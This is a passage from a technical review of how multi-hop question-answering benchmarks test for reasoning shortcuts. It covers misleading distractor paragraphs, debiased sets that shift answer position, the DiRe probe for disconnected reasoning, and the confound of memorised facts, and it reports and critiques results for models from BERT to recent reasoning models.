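| Llama-2-70B | 53.9 | 54.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 58.0 | 58.0 |

Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that language models use subtler shortcuts than word overlap. They point out that no other paragraph links a fake AddDoc paragraph to the question. A simpler explanation is also possible, which is that a language model may know that the Valencia Street Circuit is a racetrack, or that Tata has its headquarters in Mumbai.

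One test adds fake paragraphs that read like real encyclopedia text and form a complete but false chain of reasoning. For example, a HotpotQA question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game by Bally Midway. The game is *Spy Hunter*, and the creator of the remake is Adam Dawes. The first fake paragraph describes *Road Blaster*, a 1983 vehicular combat game by Atari, and the second names Jonathan Fields as the creator of its 2003 remake. GPT-4 answered "Jonathan Fields", even though the false chain has the wrong developer for the original game. All its other details fit the question.

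The method starts from pairs of sub-questions that people had already written for HotpotQA questions. Another example is a question about the seating capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs ice hockey team played its home games.

1. A program analyses the grammar of a sub-question to find its main entity, here "arena", and leaves that unchanged.
2. It looks for a word that describes something else in the sub-question, such as "home" in "home games".
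3. It replaces that detail. If the detail is a name, GPT-4 invents another of the same type. Otherwise the language model RoBERTa suggests words that fit the sentence, and the program keeps one that is plausible but sufficiently different. In this case "home" becomes "playoff".
4. GPT-4 writes a paragraph that answers the altered sub-question with an invented entity, the "Maple Leaf Arena", and a second paragraph that gives this arena 4,500 seats.
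5. The two paragraphs replace two of the original distractors.

The correct answer is about the Androscoggin Bank Colisée. A reader can rule out the Maple Leaf Arena only by noticing that the team used it for playoff games.

This produced 679 examples, 547 with a changed name and 132 with another change. Bhuiya and colleagues inspected 100 of the examples with changed names and found no contradictions. They also checked all of the other 132 and discarded 13 that contained a contradiction.

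They then gave 49 questions to five people and concluded that the misleading documents do not affect human readers. The evidence is thin. Although the participants saw only the relevant sentences and chose from four or five options, their average accuracy was 70.6%. Taking the majority answer to each question raises this to 84.6%. No group answered the same questions without the misleading documents, so the study can't show how much difference those documents made. Some participants said finding the answer was "a bit tricky".

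Every model did worse with the plausible distractors. The table includes Longformer, an older type of model that Bhuiya and colleagues trained on HotpotQA for comparison. The last two columns give the loss in F1 points when the distractors formed a chain and when they came from unrelated chains.

| Model | F1, original | F1, with fakes | Loss, fakes form a chain | Loss, fakes unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
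| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 15 | 7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 16 | 13 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 21 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 24 | 25 |
| Longformer | 82.1 | 62.2 | 18 | 23 |

Scores fell further with more misleading documents. GPT-3.5 lost about 21 points with two and 35 with four. GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, lost fewer points. On a sample of 250 questions, its score fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two misleading documents and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four.

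Scores for the two open Llama models and Mixtral fell more when the fake documents formed a chain, while Longformer's fell more when they didn't. Bhuiya and colleagues take this to mean that trained models like Longformer match words, whereas language models follow misleading chains. GPT-3.5 doesn't fit the pattern, and the chained and unchained groups contain different questions, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

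In another comparison, all the fake documents came from the second sub-question, as in AddDoc, and formed no false chain. The language models still lost between 8 and 16 points, so the missing chain can't be the only reason that AddDoc had no effect on them. AddDoc's fakes probably failed in part because they made little sense.

These results are weaker evidence of shortcut learning than a failure on AddDoc would be. A model that reaches "Jonathan Fields" through the false chain has to identify *Road Blaster* in one paragraph and find its remake in another. It is doing multi-hop reasoning, but from the wrong starting point because it overlooked "Bally Midway". A model could also reach the same answer by matching "2003 remake" and skipping the first hop, as it might with AddDoc, and which of the two happened can't be determined from the answer alone.

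### Reasoning models with distracting text

Newer language models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which should give them a chance to check details such as the game's developer. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven such models, all from 2025, on eleven datasets. For MuSiQue, they compared contexts with no distractors, with unrelated documents, and with "hard" distractors that resemble the question. The hard distractors come from MuSiQue itself and were not designed to mislead these particular models.

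| Model | No distractors | Unrelated documents | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 45.0 | 8.1 |

The drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro is especially large, because the scoring is generous. Lee and colleagues report pass@*k*, which counts a question as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. For a question with *c* correct answers in *n* attempts, the estimate is

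pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. They set *k* to 8 for benchmarks that don't specify it, which presumably includes MuSiQue. A model with a one-in-four chance on each independent attempt would then score about 90%. A score of 37.4 therefore implies that the distractors led the model to the same kind of failure again and again.

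The exact figures are less certain. Lee and colleagues report a score of 22.2 for Qwen3-30B-A3B with hard distractors in their main comparison, but 46.5 when they use it as the starting point for a training experiment. They describe it as the same model in both cases and do not explain the difference, which is large enough to suggest that details of the set-up matter a great deal.

They also trained three of the smaller models by reinforcement learning on a separate collection of noisy examples, rewarding correct answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score on MuSiQue with hard distractors rose from 8.1 to 34.3. Unlike the retraining in 2019, this training used distractors from other sources, so the model can't have improved just by learning the peculiarities of MuSiQue's distractors. Its score was still far below the 60.0 it achieved without distractors, and the other two models gained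 only four or five points.

Lee and colleagues tried a second reward for quoting or paraphrasing the useful part of the context. This improved the averages over the eleven datasets, but on MuSiQue's hard distractors it beat the simpler reward for only one of the three models (51.9 against 50.3 for Qwen3-30B-A3B). Rewarding a model for finding the evidence resembles training the 2019 baseline to mark supporting sentences, which also helped inconsistently.

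In January 2026, Zhang, Meng and Collier reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*. They reported that "thinking" models scored as well in long, noisy contexts as they did with the supporting documents alone. Each question came with 18 documents, two supporting and 16 distractors. The test used 1,246 questions from MuSiQue and 402 from NeoQA, a dataset whose questions are about invented news events, so models cannot answer them from memory.

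Their claim rests on a single model, Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode. With only the supporting documents, it scored 71.64% on NeoQA and 44.70 EM on MuSiQue. In the paper's own analysis, distractors lowered every model's score on MuSiQue, including this one's. The match therefore appears to hold for NeoQA, where the model seemed to benefit from the extra documents. NeoQA is a multiple-choice test, so a distractor can only mislead a model towards an answer on the list. Distractors hurt reasoning models on MuSiQue in both studies, but the size of the effect differs.

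Zhang and colleagues also show that a score can fall for reasons unrelated to misleading content. Ministral-8B scored 37.40 on MuSiQue with the supporting documents alone, 29.71 when they came first among 18 documents, and 18.67 when they were in the middle. Adding the distractors therefore lowered the score by about 8 points, and moving the supporting documents lowered it by another 11. Anyone who adds documents to a test should keep the supporting documents in the same positions or randomize their positions, as AddDoc does.

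To separate finding the evidence from combining it, the researchers told the models which two documents contained the answer. When those documents were in different parts of the context, the hint raised Qwen3-8B's MuSiQue score by 7 to 8 points without thinking and by 4 to 5 points with thinking. The smaller gain with thinking suggests that thinking already helped the model find the right documents, though not every time. Missed evidence may not account for the whole gain, because the hint also makes the task easier by letting the model ignore the other 16 documents.

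Longer reasoning by itself does not reliably protect models from misleading documents. Lee and colleagues found that models wrote more and answered less accurately as distractors became more similar to the question. The extra reasoning may not have caused the errors, because harder questions tend to produce both longer reasoning and more errors. Zhang and colleagues control for difficulty by running one model on the same questions with and without its thinking mode. On NeoQA, the model produced an average of 1,485 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question with thinking, about six times the 243 it produced without.

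## Debiased sets that shift the answer's position

Adding misleading documents gives a model wrong answers to choose from. A milder test keeps the same evidence but moves the answer to another place in its paragraph. This tests for position bias, because a model that has learned to look in the first sentence should do worse when the answer is in the second or third.

*Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed how strongly a model can learn to rely on the answer's position. BERT was trained on only the 28,263 SQuAD training questions whose answers are in the first sentence of the passage. It scored 85.81 F1 on development questions with first-sentence answers but 12.12 on the others, for an overall score of 37.48. When trained on a random sample of the same size, BERT scored 85.06 overall.

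This bias depends on how skewed the training data is. About a third of the answers in the full SQuAD training set are in the first sentence of the passage. When Ko and colleagues trained BERT on all of it, the model scored almost the same on both groups of questions (88.68 and 88.61). So a moderate skew towards the first sentence doesn't necessarily bias a model.

Models like BERT can pick up the habit easily because they answer by predicting a position. For each word *i*, they estimate the probability *p*<sub>i</sub> that the answer starts there. Ko and colleagues countered the bias by adding a bonus *b*<sub>i</sub> during training, equal to 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 for all others:

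*p̂*<sub>i</sub> = softmax(log *p*<sub>i</sub> + *g* *b*<sub>i</sub>).

The training error depends on *p̂*, but the model answers test questions with *p* alone. Since the bonus already favours the first sentence, learning to favour it too reduces the training error less. With *g* fixed at 1, BERT's score rose only to 42.24 F1, but it reached 81.64 when the model learned *g* for each example. The size of the bonus probably explains the difference. A *g* of 1 multiplies the odds of a first-sentence word by *e*, or about 2.7. The learned values averaged 7.42, and a *g* of that size multiplies the odds by about 1,700.

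### Four ways to add a sentence

The four debiased test sets that Ho and colleagues built in 2023 target position bias rather than word overlap or entity type. They had found the word-overlap shortcut to be rare in 2WikiMultiHopQA, and they considered HotpotQA-small, where it was common, too small to give reliable results. When they counted how many supporting sentences come first in their paragraph, they found a bias towards the first sentence in both datasets and in the full HotpotQA. This bias was strongest in 2WikiMultiHopQA, and stronger for comparison questions than for bridge questions.

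Each debiased set contains the same development questions with extra text in every paragraph. This text has to come before the original opening to move the answer out of the first sentence.

| Set | Added text |
|---|---|
| AddUnrelated | One random sentence of 12 to 20 tokens from a collection of revised sentences in academic papers |
| AddRelated | One short, harmless sentence about the paragraph's subject |
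| Add2 | The related sentence, then the unrelated one |
| Add2Swap | The unrelated sentence, then the related one |

For example, one 2WikiMultiHopQA paragraph begins by describing *How Moscha Came Back* as a 1914 silent comedy directed by Phillips Smalley. The related sentences come from templates, such as "#Name is a nice film", so in AddRelated this paragraph could begin "How Moscha Came Back is a nice film", with the description second. In Add2Swap, a sentence from an academic paper comes first, the related sentence second and the description third.

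### One model, trained in four ways

To test whether learning the intermediate steps reduces shortcuts, Ho and colleagues used a model based on BigBird, a 2020 language model designed for long texts.

1. The system selects paragraphs that match names in the question, then follows hyperlinks from these to find paragraphs for the second hop. A separate model ranks paragraphs by how likely they are to contain supporting sentences.
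2. BigBird converts the question and the selected paragraphs, joined into one long text, into vectors.
3. Classifiers predict the kind of answer and its position, much as in single-paragraph BERT.

The model can learn two further tasks. One is to mark the supporting sentences. The other is to predict relations between entities, such as the "date of birth" relation between Albert Einstein and 14 March 1879. If the text contains *N* entities, the model has to classify *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs, most of which have no relation. With all three tasks, training minimises

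*L* = 4*L*<sub>sentences</sub> + 15*L*<sub>relations</sub> + *L*<sub>answer</sub>,

where each *L* is the error on one task. Ho and colleagues chose the weights after trying several values.

They trained four versions, which learned answers alone, answers and sentences, answers and relations, or all three. On the original 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, the extra tasks helped only slightly, raising exact match (EM) from 72.03 with answers alone to 73.60 with all three.

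### Results on 2WikiMultiHopQA

The table shows the drop in EM on each debiased set as a percentage of the same model's original score, averaged over five random versions of the set.

| Training | AddUnrelated | AddRelated | Add2 | Add2Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 13.40% | 3.55% | 12.32% | 18.99% |
| Answers and sentences | 11.00% | 4.16% | 11.22% | 17.62% |
| Answers and relations | 7.73% | 2.80% | 8.38% | 13.12% |
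| All three | 8.86% | 3.16% | 9.09% | 14.53% |

These percentages are relative to each model's original score. The answer-only model started at an EM of 72.03, so its 13.40% fall on AddUnrelated is 9.7 points (0.134 × 72.03), which leaves an EM of 62.4. The model with all three tasks lost 6.5 points and scored 67.1.

Ho and colleagues conclude that the intermediate tasks help to prevent reasoning shortcuts, but the benefit seems to come mainly from the relation task. The model trained on answers and relations had the smallest drop in performance on every set, and adding the sentence task made the drops larger. This may be because the supporting sentences are also biased towards the first position, so learning to mark them could reinforce the model's bias towards that position.

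The five versions of each set gave similar results. On AddUnrelated, the answer-only model's score fell by 13.06% to 13.79%, and the score of the model with all three tasks fell by 8.41% to 9.10%. But the versions differed only in their added sentences. Ho and colleagues trained with a fixed random seed and report no repeated training runs, so chance in training could explain some of the difference between the models.

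### Nearly all of the loss is on comparison questions

Ho and colleagues also split the results by question type, using one of the five versions of each set. Here "comparison" includes bridge-comparison questions.

| Training | Comparison, AddUnrelated | Comparison, Add2Swap | Bridge, AddUnrelated | Bridge, Add2Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 24.65% | 35.26% | 1.65% | 2.54% |
| Answers and sentences | 17.50% | 30.53% | 4.08% | 4.76% |
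| Answers and relations | 14.19% | 23.38% | 1.92% | 2.56% |
| All three | 13.65% | 25.02% | 3.13% | 3.43% |

On AddUnrelated, the answer-only model lost 19.5 points on comparison questions and 1.1 on bridge questions. Comparison questions make up 46.0% of the development set, so they account for about 94% of the model's total drop. The extra tasks didn't reduce the drop on bridge questions, where the answer-only model lost the least on both sets in the table, although the differences are small.

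The word-overlap and entity-type shortcuts in earlier studies mostly let a model skip the first hop of a bridge question. On a comparison question, position bias instead helps the model find the evidence. For example, when asked "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?", a model that looks only at first sentences finds both names and both birth dates, but it still has to compare the dates to choose the right name.

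The answer-only model's score on comparison questions fell from 78.98 EM to 51.13 on Add2Swap, about what guessing between two options would give. The model may have stopped finding the dates, or stopped connecting them with the right names. Either failure would be a weakness, but it wouldn't mean that the model had answered the original questions without combining paragraphs.

### Could the odd sentences cause the fall?

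The model never saw anything in training like a sentence from an academic paper at the start of a film summary. But its performance barely dropped on bridge questions, whose paragraphs received the same kind of sentence. If the odd text had confused the model in general, or misled the step that selects paragraphs, performance on bridge questions should have suffered too.

The distance that the original text moved can't fully explain the drops in performance either. Add2 and Add2Swap contain the same two kinds of sentence in a different order, so they push the original opening back equally far on average. Yet on comparison questions, the answer-only model's performance fell by 21.99% on Add2 and 35.26% on Add2Swap.

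The start of the paragraph therefore also matters. Wikipedia summaries usually open with the name of their subject. Add2 keeps a name at the start, whereas Add2Swap and AddUnrelated put an academic sentence there. Since the system joins its paragraphs into one text, the model may use the opening name to detect where a new paragraph begins and whose dates follow. This explanation is untested, but it would also account for the small effect on bridge questions, where the model doesn't have to match two dates with two people.

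AddRelated hardly removes the bias on many comparison questions. These questions ask which of two films or people fits a description, so the answer is the title of a paragraph, and the added sentence repeats that title. For example, "How Moscha Came Back is a nice film" puts the answer in the first sentence again. The answer-only model's performance fell by only 6.81% on comparison questions. The related sentences are also probably shorter than the unrelated ones, so the difference between AddRelated and AddUnrelated doesn't isolate the effect of relevance.

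A better control would add the same academic sentences at the end of each paragraph, making the text just as odd without moving the answer. If scores stayed the same, the oddity alone could not explain the drop. Another would add an ordinary sentence of equal length at the start, but Ho and colleagues report neither control.

### Inconsistent results on HotpotQA-small

On HotpotQA-small, extra training sometimes made the falls larger. A negative number means that the score rose.

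| Training | AddUnrelated | AddRelated | Add2 | Add2Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 3.01% | 4.04% | 1.65% | 3.96% |
| Answers and sentences | 1.13% | −0.51% | 0.08% | 1.77% |
| Answers and relations | 6.73% | −0.92% | 4.02% | 6.89% |
| All three | 5.05% | 1.26% | 1.83% | 3.58% |

The relation task gave the best results on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but here it gave the worst on three of the four sets. The development set has only 917 questions, so a 3.01% fall from 52.89 EM is about 15 questions, and the 5.05% fall for the model with all three tasks is about 25. The results also varied more between versions of the same set. On AddUnrelated, the answer-only model's fall ranged from 0.21% to 4.75%.

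Ho and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the question types. Comparison questions make up only 22.0% of HotpotQA-small, and their position bias is weaker than in 2WikiMultiHopQA, so the extra tasks have less bias to correct. This explains why the drops are small, but not why training on the extra tasks should make them larger. Even on the comparison questions alone, the model trained on all three tasks fell by 18.11% on AddUnrelated, against 11.41% for the answer-only model. With about 200 such questions, the first model lost 21 correct answers and the second lost 13, a difference that could easily be chance.

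They also suggest that the relation task was too hard to be useful. HotpotQA-small has 2,526 kinds of relation and 3,671 training questions, whereas 2WikiMultiHopQA has 33 kinds and 167,454 questions. The model predicted the full set of relations correctly for about 6% of the HotpotQA-small questions, compared with 46% for 2WikiMultiHopQA.

### What the sets can show about other shortcuts

Moving a paragraph's text further down leaves the entity-type and word-overlap shortcuts intact. If the bonobo paragraph began with an extra sentence, it would still be the only one of the ten about an animal. The words "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" would still appear next to Peter Schmeichel's honour. A model that relied entirely on either shortcut could pass all four tests.

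Training that reduces position bias may not reduce other shortcuts. In experiments by Shinoda and colleagues, for example, rebalancing the training data corrected only the position shortcut. The results of Ho and colleagues therefore support a narrower claim than their conclusion about reasoning shortcuts. Learning relations made one model's answers to 2WikiMultiHopQA comparison questions less dependent on how a paragraph begins, but it did not make the model more robust when the researchers changed the questions.

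### Position bias in current language models

A language model that has not trained on a benchmark has had no chance to learn where its answers usually lie. Research on current models instead asks whether they overlook documents in certain parts of a long context. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and moved that document between five positions. They measured the gap between the best and worst positions,

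Δ = max EM − min EM.

On 500 English questions, Δ was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2, all without extended reasoning. Because Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest of five noisy scores, even an unbiased model would show some gap. The larger models therefore had little measurable bias in English. The DeepSeek models' scores were even closer together when they reasoned at length before answering.

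This test was easy because only one document mattered and Li and colleagues drew the other 19 at random, so few would have resembled the question. Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects on two-hop questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, though with smaller and older models. On inference questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 30.03 EM when both supporting documents were among the first six of 18, 11.96 when they were in the middle six and 10.28 when they were in the last six. On compositional questions, the corresponding scores were 41.58, 34.89 and 34.81.

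Needing two documents makes the problem worse, because a model can fail by overlooking either one. On MuSiQue, Ministral-8B scored 21.54 with one document near the beginning and one in the middle, below the 24.19 average of its scores with both near the beginning and with both in the middle. Zhang and colleagues call this the "weakest link effect".

Neither study moved the answer within its paragraph, so they don't show how current models would do on the four debiased sets.

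## Removing supporting paragraphs to measure disconnected reasoning

Single-paragraph BERT showed that a model could do well on HotpotQA without combining paragraphs, but not how often other models answered this way. In 2020, Trivedi and colleagues tried to measure this for any given model by removing supporting paragraphs from the context, one at a time, and checking how much of the model's score remained.

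Their example is a question about which country gained independence when the Cold War started. One supporting paragraph gives 1947 as the start of the Cold War, and the other mentions that India became independent in 1947. A model that reasons as intended uses the year to connect the two. But no other paragraph in the context mentions a country becoming independent at a particular time, so a model can answer "India" without using the Cold War's start date. It can also identify both supporting paragraphs by looking for one about the Cold War and, separately, one about independence.

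Trivedi and colleagues define disconnected reasoning as reaching an answer from separate parts of the evidence without using one part to select or interpret another. A model has to start somewhere, so it may find one paragraph independently, as long as it uses that paragraph to find or interpret the other.

### The DiRe condition

The test for disconnected reasoning, or DiRe, works as follows for a question with two supporting paragraphs, *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>.

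1. Remove *f*<sub>1</sub> from the context, and record the model's answer and its confidence in that answer.
2. Put *f*<sub>1</sub> back, remove *f*<sub>2</sub>, and record the answer and confidence again.
3. Keep the answer with the higher confidence.
4. If that answer is correct, the model meets the DiRe condition on this question.

The model never receives both paragraphs at once, so it can't have used one to interpret the other. Without the Cold War paragraph, a model that relies on the shortcut still answers "India" with high confidence. Without the independence paragraph, it can only make a low-confidence guess, so "India" becomes the final answer. To identify the supporting paragraphs, Trivedi and colleagues pool the ones the model selects in the two runs.

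With more than two supporting paragraphs, they divide the set into two groups in every possible way and remove each group in turn. A set of *n* paragraphs has 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> − 1 such divisions, so there are three for three paragraphs and seven for four. The model meets the condition if it gets the right answer under any of them. Every division matters because a model might connect two of three paragraphs properly and ignore the third, and only the division that keeps those two together would reveal this.

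To turn the condition into a score, Trivedi and colleagues take the lower of two numbers for each question, the model's ordinary score and its score on the probe (the versions with paragraphs removed). The average over all questions is the part of the model's score that disconnected reasoning can account for. Suppose a model answers four questions with these F1 scores:

| Question | Ordinary score | Probe score | Lower of the two |
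|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

The model has an F1 of 75, with 37.5 points attributed to disconnected reasoning and 37.5 to combining paragraphs. The disconnected reasoning score uses the lower of the ordinary and probe scores for each question because of cases like question C. The model got C right only when a paragraph was missing, so C added nothing to the ordinary score and there is nothing to subtract for it. Subtracting the average probe score from the average ordinary score would subtract C's points anyway, leaving only 12.5 points for combining paragraphs.

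### How much of XLNet's score needed both paragraphs

Trivedi and colleagues applied the probe to two models trained on HotpotQA. XLNet-Base, a 2019 language model that could process all ten paragraphs together, scored 71.9 answer F1. The other model, their own version of the much simpler 2018 baseline from the HotpotQA paper, scored 60.2.

According to the probe, only 17.5 of XLNet's 71.9 points came from combining paragraphs. The baseline gained about the same number of points this way, so nearly all of XLNet's 11.7-point lead came from better disconnected reasoning. When the models also had to name the supporting paragraphs, XLNet led by 14 points, only 3 of which came from combining paragraphs.

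Neither model had been trained on contexts with a supporting paragraph missing. If unfamiliarity with such contexts lowered their probe scores, the probe would underestimate disconnected reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues therefore also ran the probe after training the models on 1% and 5% of the altered questions. They found that the results hardly changed, and they report the average of the three runs.

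To check the probe, they built a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time, like single-paragraph BERT. This model cannot combine paragraphs, so its 67.4 F1 on the ordinary questions must come entirely from disconnected reasoning. It scored nearly the same on the probe, which shows that the probe detects disconnected reasoning when a model can do nothing else.

This check doesn't cover the opposite error, in which the probe labels good reasoning as disconnected. Testing for that error would require a model known to combine paragraphs. The nearest available comparison is the 2019 study of graduate students, who scored only about five F1 points lower without the paragraph that identifies the bridge entity. Under the probe's logic, only those five points would count as combining paragraphs, even though the students could surely combine them and simply answered as well as they could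 from the remaining text when one was missing. XLNet may have done the same. The 17.5 points are the part of its score that required both paragraphs, and it may have used both for a larger part when it had them.

The probe can also measure a dataset instead of a model. Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on the altered questions so that it could learn to answer from incomplete evidence. On HotpotQA, it reached 59.8 F1 for answers and 91.2 F1 for identifying the supporting paragraphs. HotpotQA includes the second task as a check on how a system reached its answer, but a model can do most of it without connecting information across paragraphs. The answer score of 59.8 underestimates what disconnected reasoning can achieve on HotpotQA, since the one-paragraph XLNet scored 67.4.

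Guo, Gong and Lai (2022) later used the probe as a training target in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*. They trained models to separate the effect of single facts from the effect of combining them. They report a 5.8-point gain in identifying supporting sentences, counting only the part of the score that depends on multi-hop reasoning.

### Requiring the model to notice missing evidence

If the Cold War paragraph is missing, a model that relies on disconnected reasoning still answers "India", and it may choose a paragraph about a war that began in 1950 as its other piece of evidence. A model that connects the two pieces of evidence would detect that 1950 and 1947 don't match. Trivedi and colleagues used this difference to build a harder test, in which a model must also classify the evidence as sufficient or insufficient.

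They turn each HotpotQA question into a group of three. One version lacks *f*<sub>1</sub>, another lacks *f*<sub>2</sub>, and the third lacks a random distractor, so all three have nine paragraphs and their length gives nothing away. The model labels each version as sufficient or insufficient, and answers the question for the sufficient one. Its score for the group is

- 0, if any of the three labels is wrong;
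- the usual score for its answer, if all three are right.

For *n* supporting paragraphs, the group has 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 versions, so two supporting paragraphs give three versions. A model that always chooses the same label scores zero, and one that labels at random gets all three versions right an eighth of the time.

A model could pass this test too without connecting the supporting paragraphs, if it can tell separately whether each one is present. Trivedi and colleagues therefore made a probe for the new test as well. It includes a version with both supporting paragraphs missing, which the model has to distinguish from the versions with one missing. After training on this probe, XLNet reached 40.7 F1, down from 59.8 on the probe for the original questions.

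The new test leaves less room for disconnected reasoning, but still a lot. The one-paragraph XLNet fell from 67.4 on the original questions to 44.1 on the new test. It labeled a context "sufficient" if more than one paragraph looked like evidence. Even with this simple method, its score of 44.1 is higher than the 40.7 that Trivedi and colleagues treat as an upper estimate for disconnected reasoning.

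#### Is the new test harder for the wrong reasons?

A score that requires three correct responses might be lower than one that requires a single correct response. To check this, Trivedi and colleagues made three copies of each question, removed a different distractor from each, and required the correct answer and evidence for all three. XLNet's exact match barely fell, so requiring three correct responses doesn't alone explain the lower scores.

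The labels could also be wrong if a distractor contains the same information as the missing paragraph. The context is then still sufficient, but a model that labels it that way is marked wrong. One HotpotQA question asks whether the game designer Greg Costikyan and John Dolmayan had the same profession. A distractor about the band System of a Down lists Dolmayan as its drummer, so the paragraph about Dolmayan is unnecessary. Crowd workers checked one random distractor for each of 115 questions and found two such replacements, or 1.7%.

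From this rate, Trivedi and colleagues estimated how much a perfect human reader would lose. If *k* of the eight distractors are replacements, the reader has a chance of 1/(*k* + 1) of naming the expected evidence in the original test, and none in the new one. With *P*(*k*) as the probability of *k* replacements, the expected loss is

Σ *P*(*k*) / (*k* + 1) ≈ 0.063,

or about 6 points of exact match, compared with the 18 or so that the models lost. But two cases out of 115 are very few. The 95% range for the rate runs from about 0.5% to 6%, and at 6% the same formula gives a loss of about 18 points. Wrong labels probably explain only a part of the fall, but the sample is too small to rule out a large part.

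#### Comparison with AddDoc

Trivedi and colleagues also compared their sufficiency test with AddDoc, which adds fake paragraphs that match the question. They again trained XLNet to use disconnected reasoning, this time scoring the answer and the supporting sentences together. It reached 47 F1 on the AddDoc version of HotpotQA, 36 on the sufficiency test, and 33 when they applied the sufficiency test to the AddDoc version.

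The comparison slightly favours the sufficiency test, because a model that gives the wrong sufficiency label gets no marks for the question, and AddDoc has no such rule. AddDoc's fake paragraphs make it harder to pick the right paragraph by its wording, while the sufficiency test penalises a model that can't tell when a paragraph is missing. This difference would explain why using both methods reduced the score further.

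### Facts the model already knows

Trivedi and colleagues point out that their probe can wrongly penalise a model that knows a removed fact. For example, a model that remembers that the Cold War began in 1947 could use that year to choose India and answer correctly without the Cold War paragraph. The probe would count this as disconnected reasoning, even though the model reasoned as intended.

They expected the sufficiency test to reduce the problem, because a model that connects its facts has an advantage in judging whether the context is complete. This holds only if the model uses only the text, not information stored from training. They also note that both methods assume the context consists of separate paragraphs in no particular order. In continuous text, deleting a sentence could leave a gap that a model learns to recognise, so replacing the sentence would be safer.

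The problem has become more serious as models have grown. In *Hi-Q*'s closed-book test, GPT-5 answered nearly twice as many MuSiQue questions correctly as GPT-4o-mini. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) reports that language models can answer 31% to 78% of the questions in multi-hop benchmarks without looking anything up. A DiRe score for such a model would reflect memory as well as shortcuts. Researchers who have removed evidence from current models' contexts have addressed this in several ways.

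#### Asking for the missing fact first

In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) removed the first-hop document from MuSiQue questions. They also asked the model the first hop as a separate question, without giving it any text, and split the results by whether it knew the answer. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on two-hop questions before and after the removal.

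| Set-up | First-hop fact unknown | First-hop fact known |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 26.0 → 20.8 | 33.6 → 33.3 |
| Writes out its reasoning | 40.3 → 14.8 | 40.2 → 30.0 |
| Trained on MuSiQue | 63.9 → 36.2 | 57.5 → 52.2 |

As expected, accuracy fell less when the model knew the missing fact, so the column for unknown facts is better evidence of shortcuts. In that column, the trained model kept 57% of its accuracy after losing a document it should have needed, while the untrained model kept 37% when it wrote out its reasoning. This fits the idea that a model learns a benchmark's shortcuts by training on its questions. But the untrained model kept 80% when it answered directly, though from a much lower starting accuracy, so training can't be the only cause.

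On longer questions, removing the first document barely changed the trained model's accuracy, even when the model could not recall the first-hop fact without it. In those cases, accuracy went from 57.7% to 54.4% on three-hop questions and from 56.2% to 57.2% on four-hop questions.

The split is imperfect because a model that fails the first-hop question may still remember the answer to the whole question, or recall the fact when the wording is different. But the split does address the case that Trivedi and colleagues described, which a closed-book test on the whole question would miss.

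In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether each context contained enough information to answer the question. When it didn't, leading models of the time were still correct in 35% to 62% of cases. Many correct answers remained after the researchers used a closed-book test to exclude questions that the model could answer with no text. Some were lucky guesses between yes and no or between two names. In others, the model supplied a connection missing from the context. For example, one question asks who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context mentions the game and says that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.

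The 35% to 62% range may be too high, because Gemini labelled 55.4% of the MuSiQue contexts as insufficient even though the questions came from MuSiQue's answerable set, which includes all the supporting paragraphs. Gemini agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test examples, but none came from MuSiQue. Even so, when the models lacked the evidence, they often answered wrongly instead of declining to answer, and a model that does this would also do badly on the sufficiency test.

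#### Changing the names

A more thorough solution is to replace real people and places with invented ones, so that models can't answer from memory. *SynthWorlds* (2025) has two versions of each question, one about real entities and one about invented ones. Without any text, models scored about 20 on the real version and close to zero on the invented one. With the text, they did at least as well on the invented version as on the real one, so new names don't seem to make the questions harder.

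Tao and colleagues introduced new names and also removed evidence. As in their test on HotpotQA, they counted how often a deletion made a model fail a question it had previously answered correctly. If a shortcut lets the model answer a two-hop question using only the paragraph that contains the answer, this measure gives 50%, whereas the DiRe probe counts the whole question as disconnected.

The average for three 2026 models was 27.4% on the original MuSiQue questions and 94.4% on the rebuilt version, which also has rewritten evidence and false chains leading to other answers. A smaller experiment with 73 questions shows what each change contributed.

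| Version of the questions | Accuracy with all evidence | Deletions that cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9% | 23.3% |
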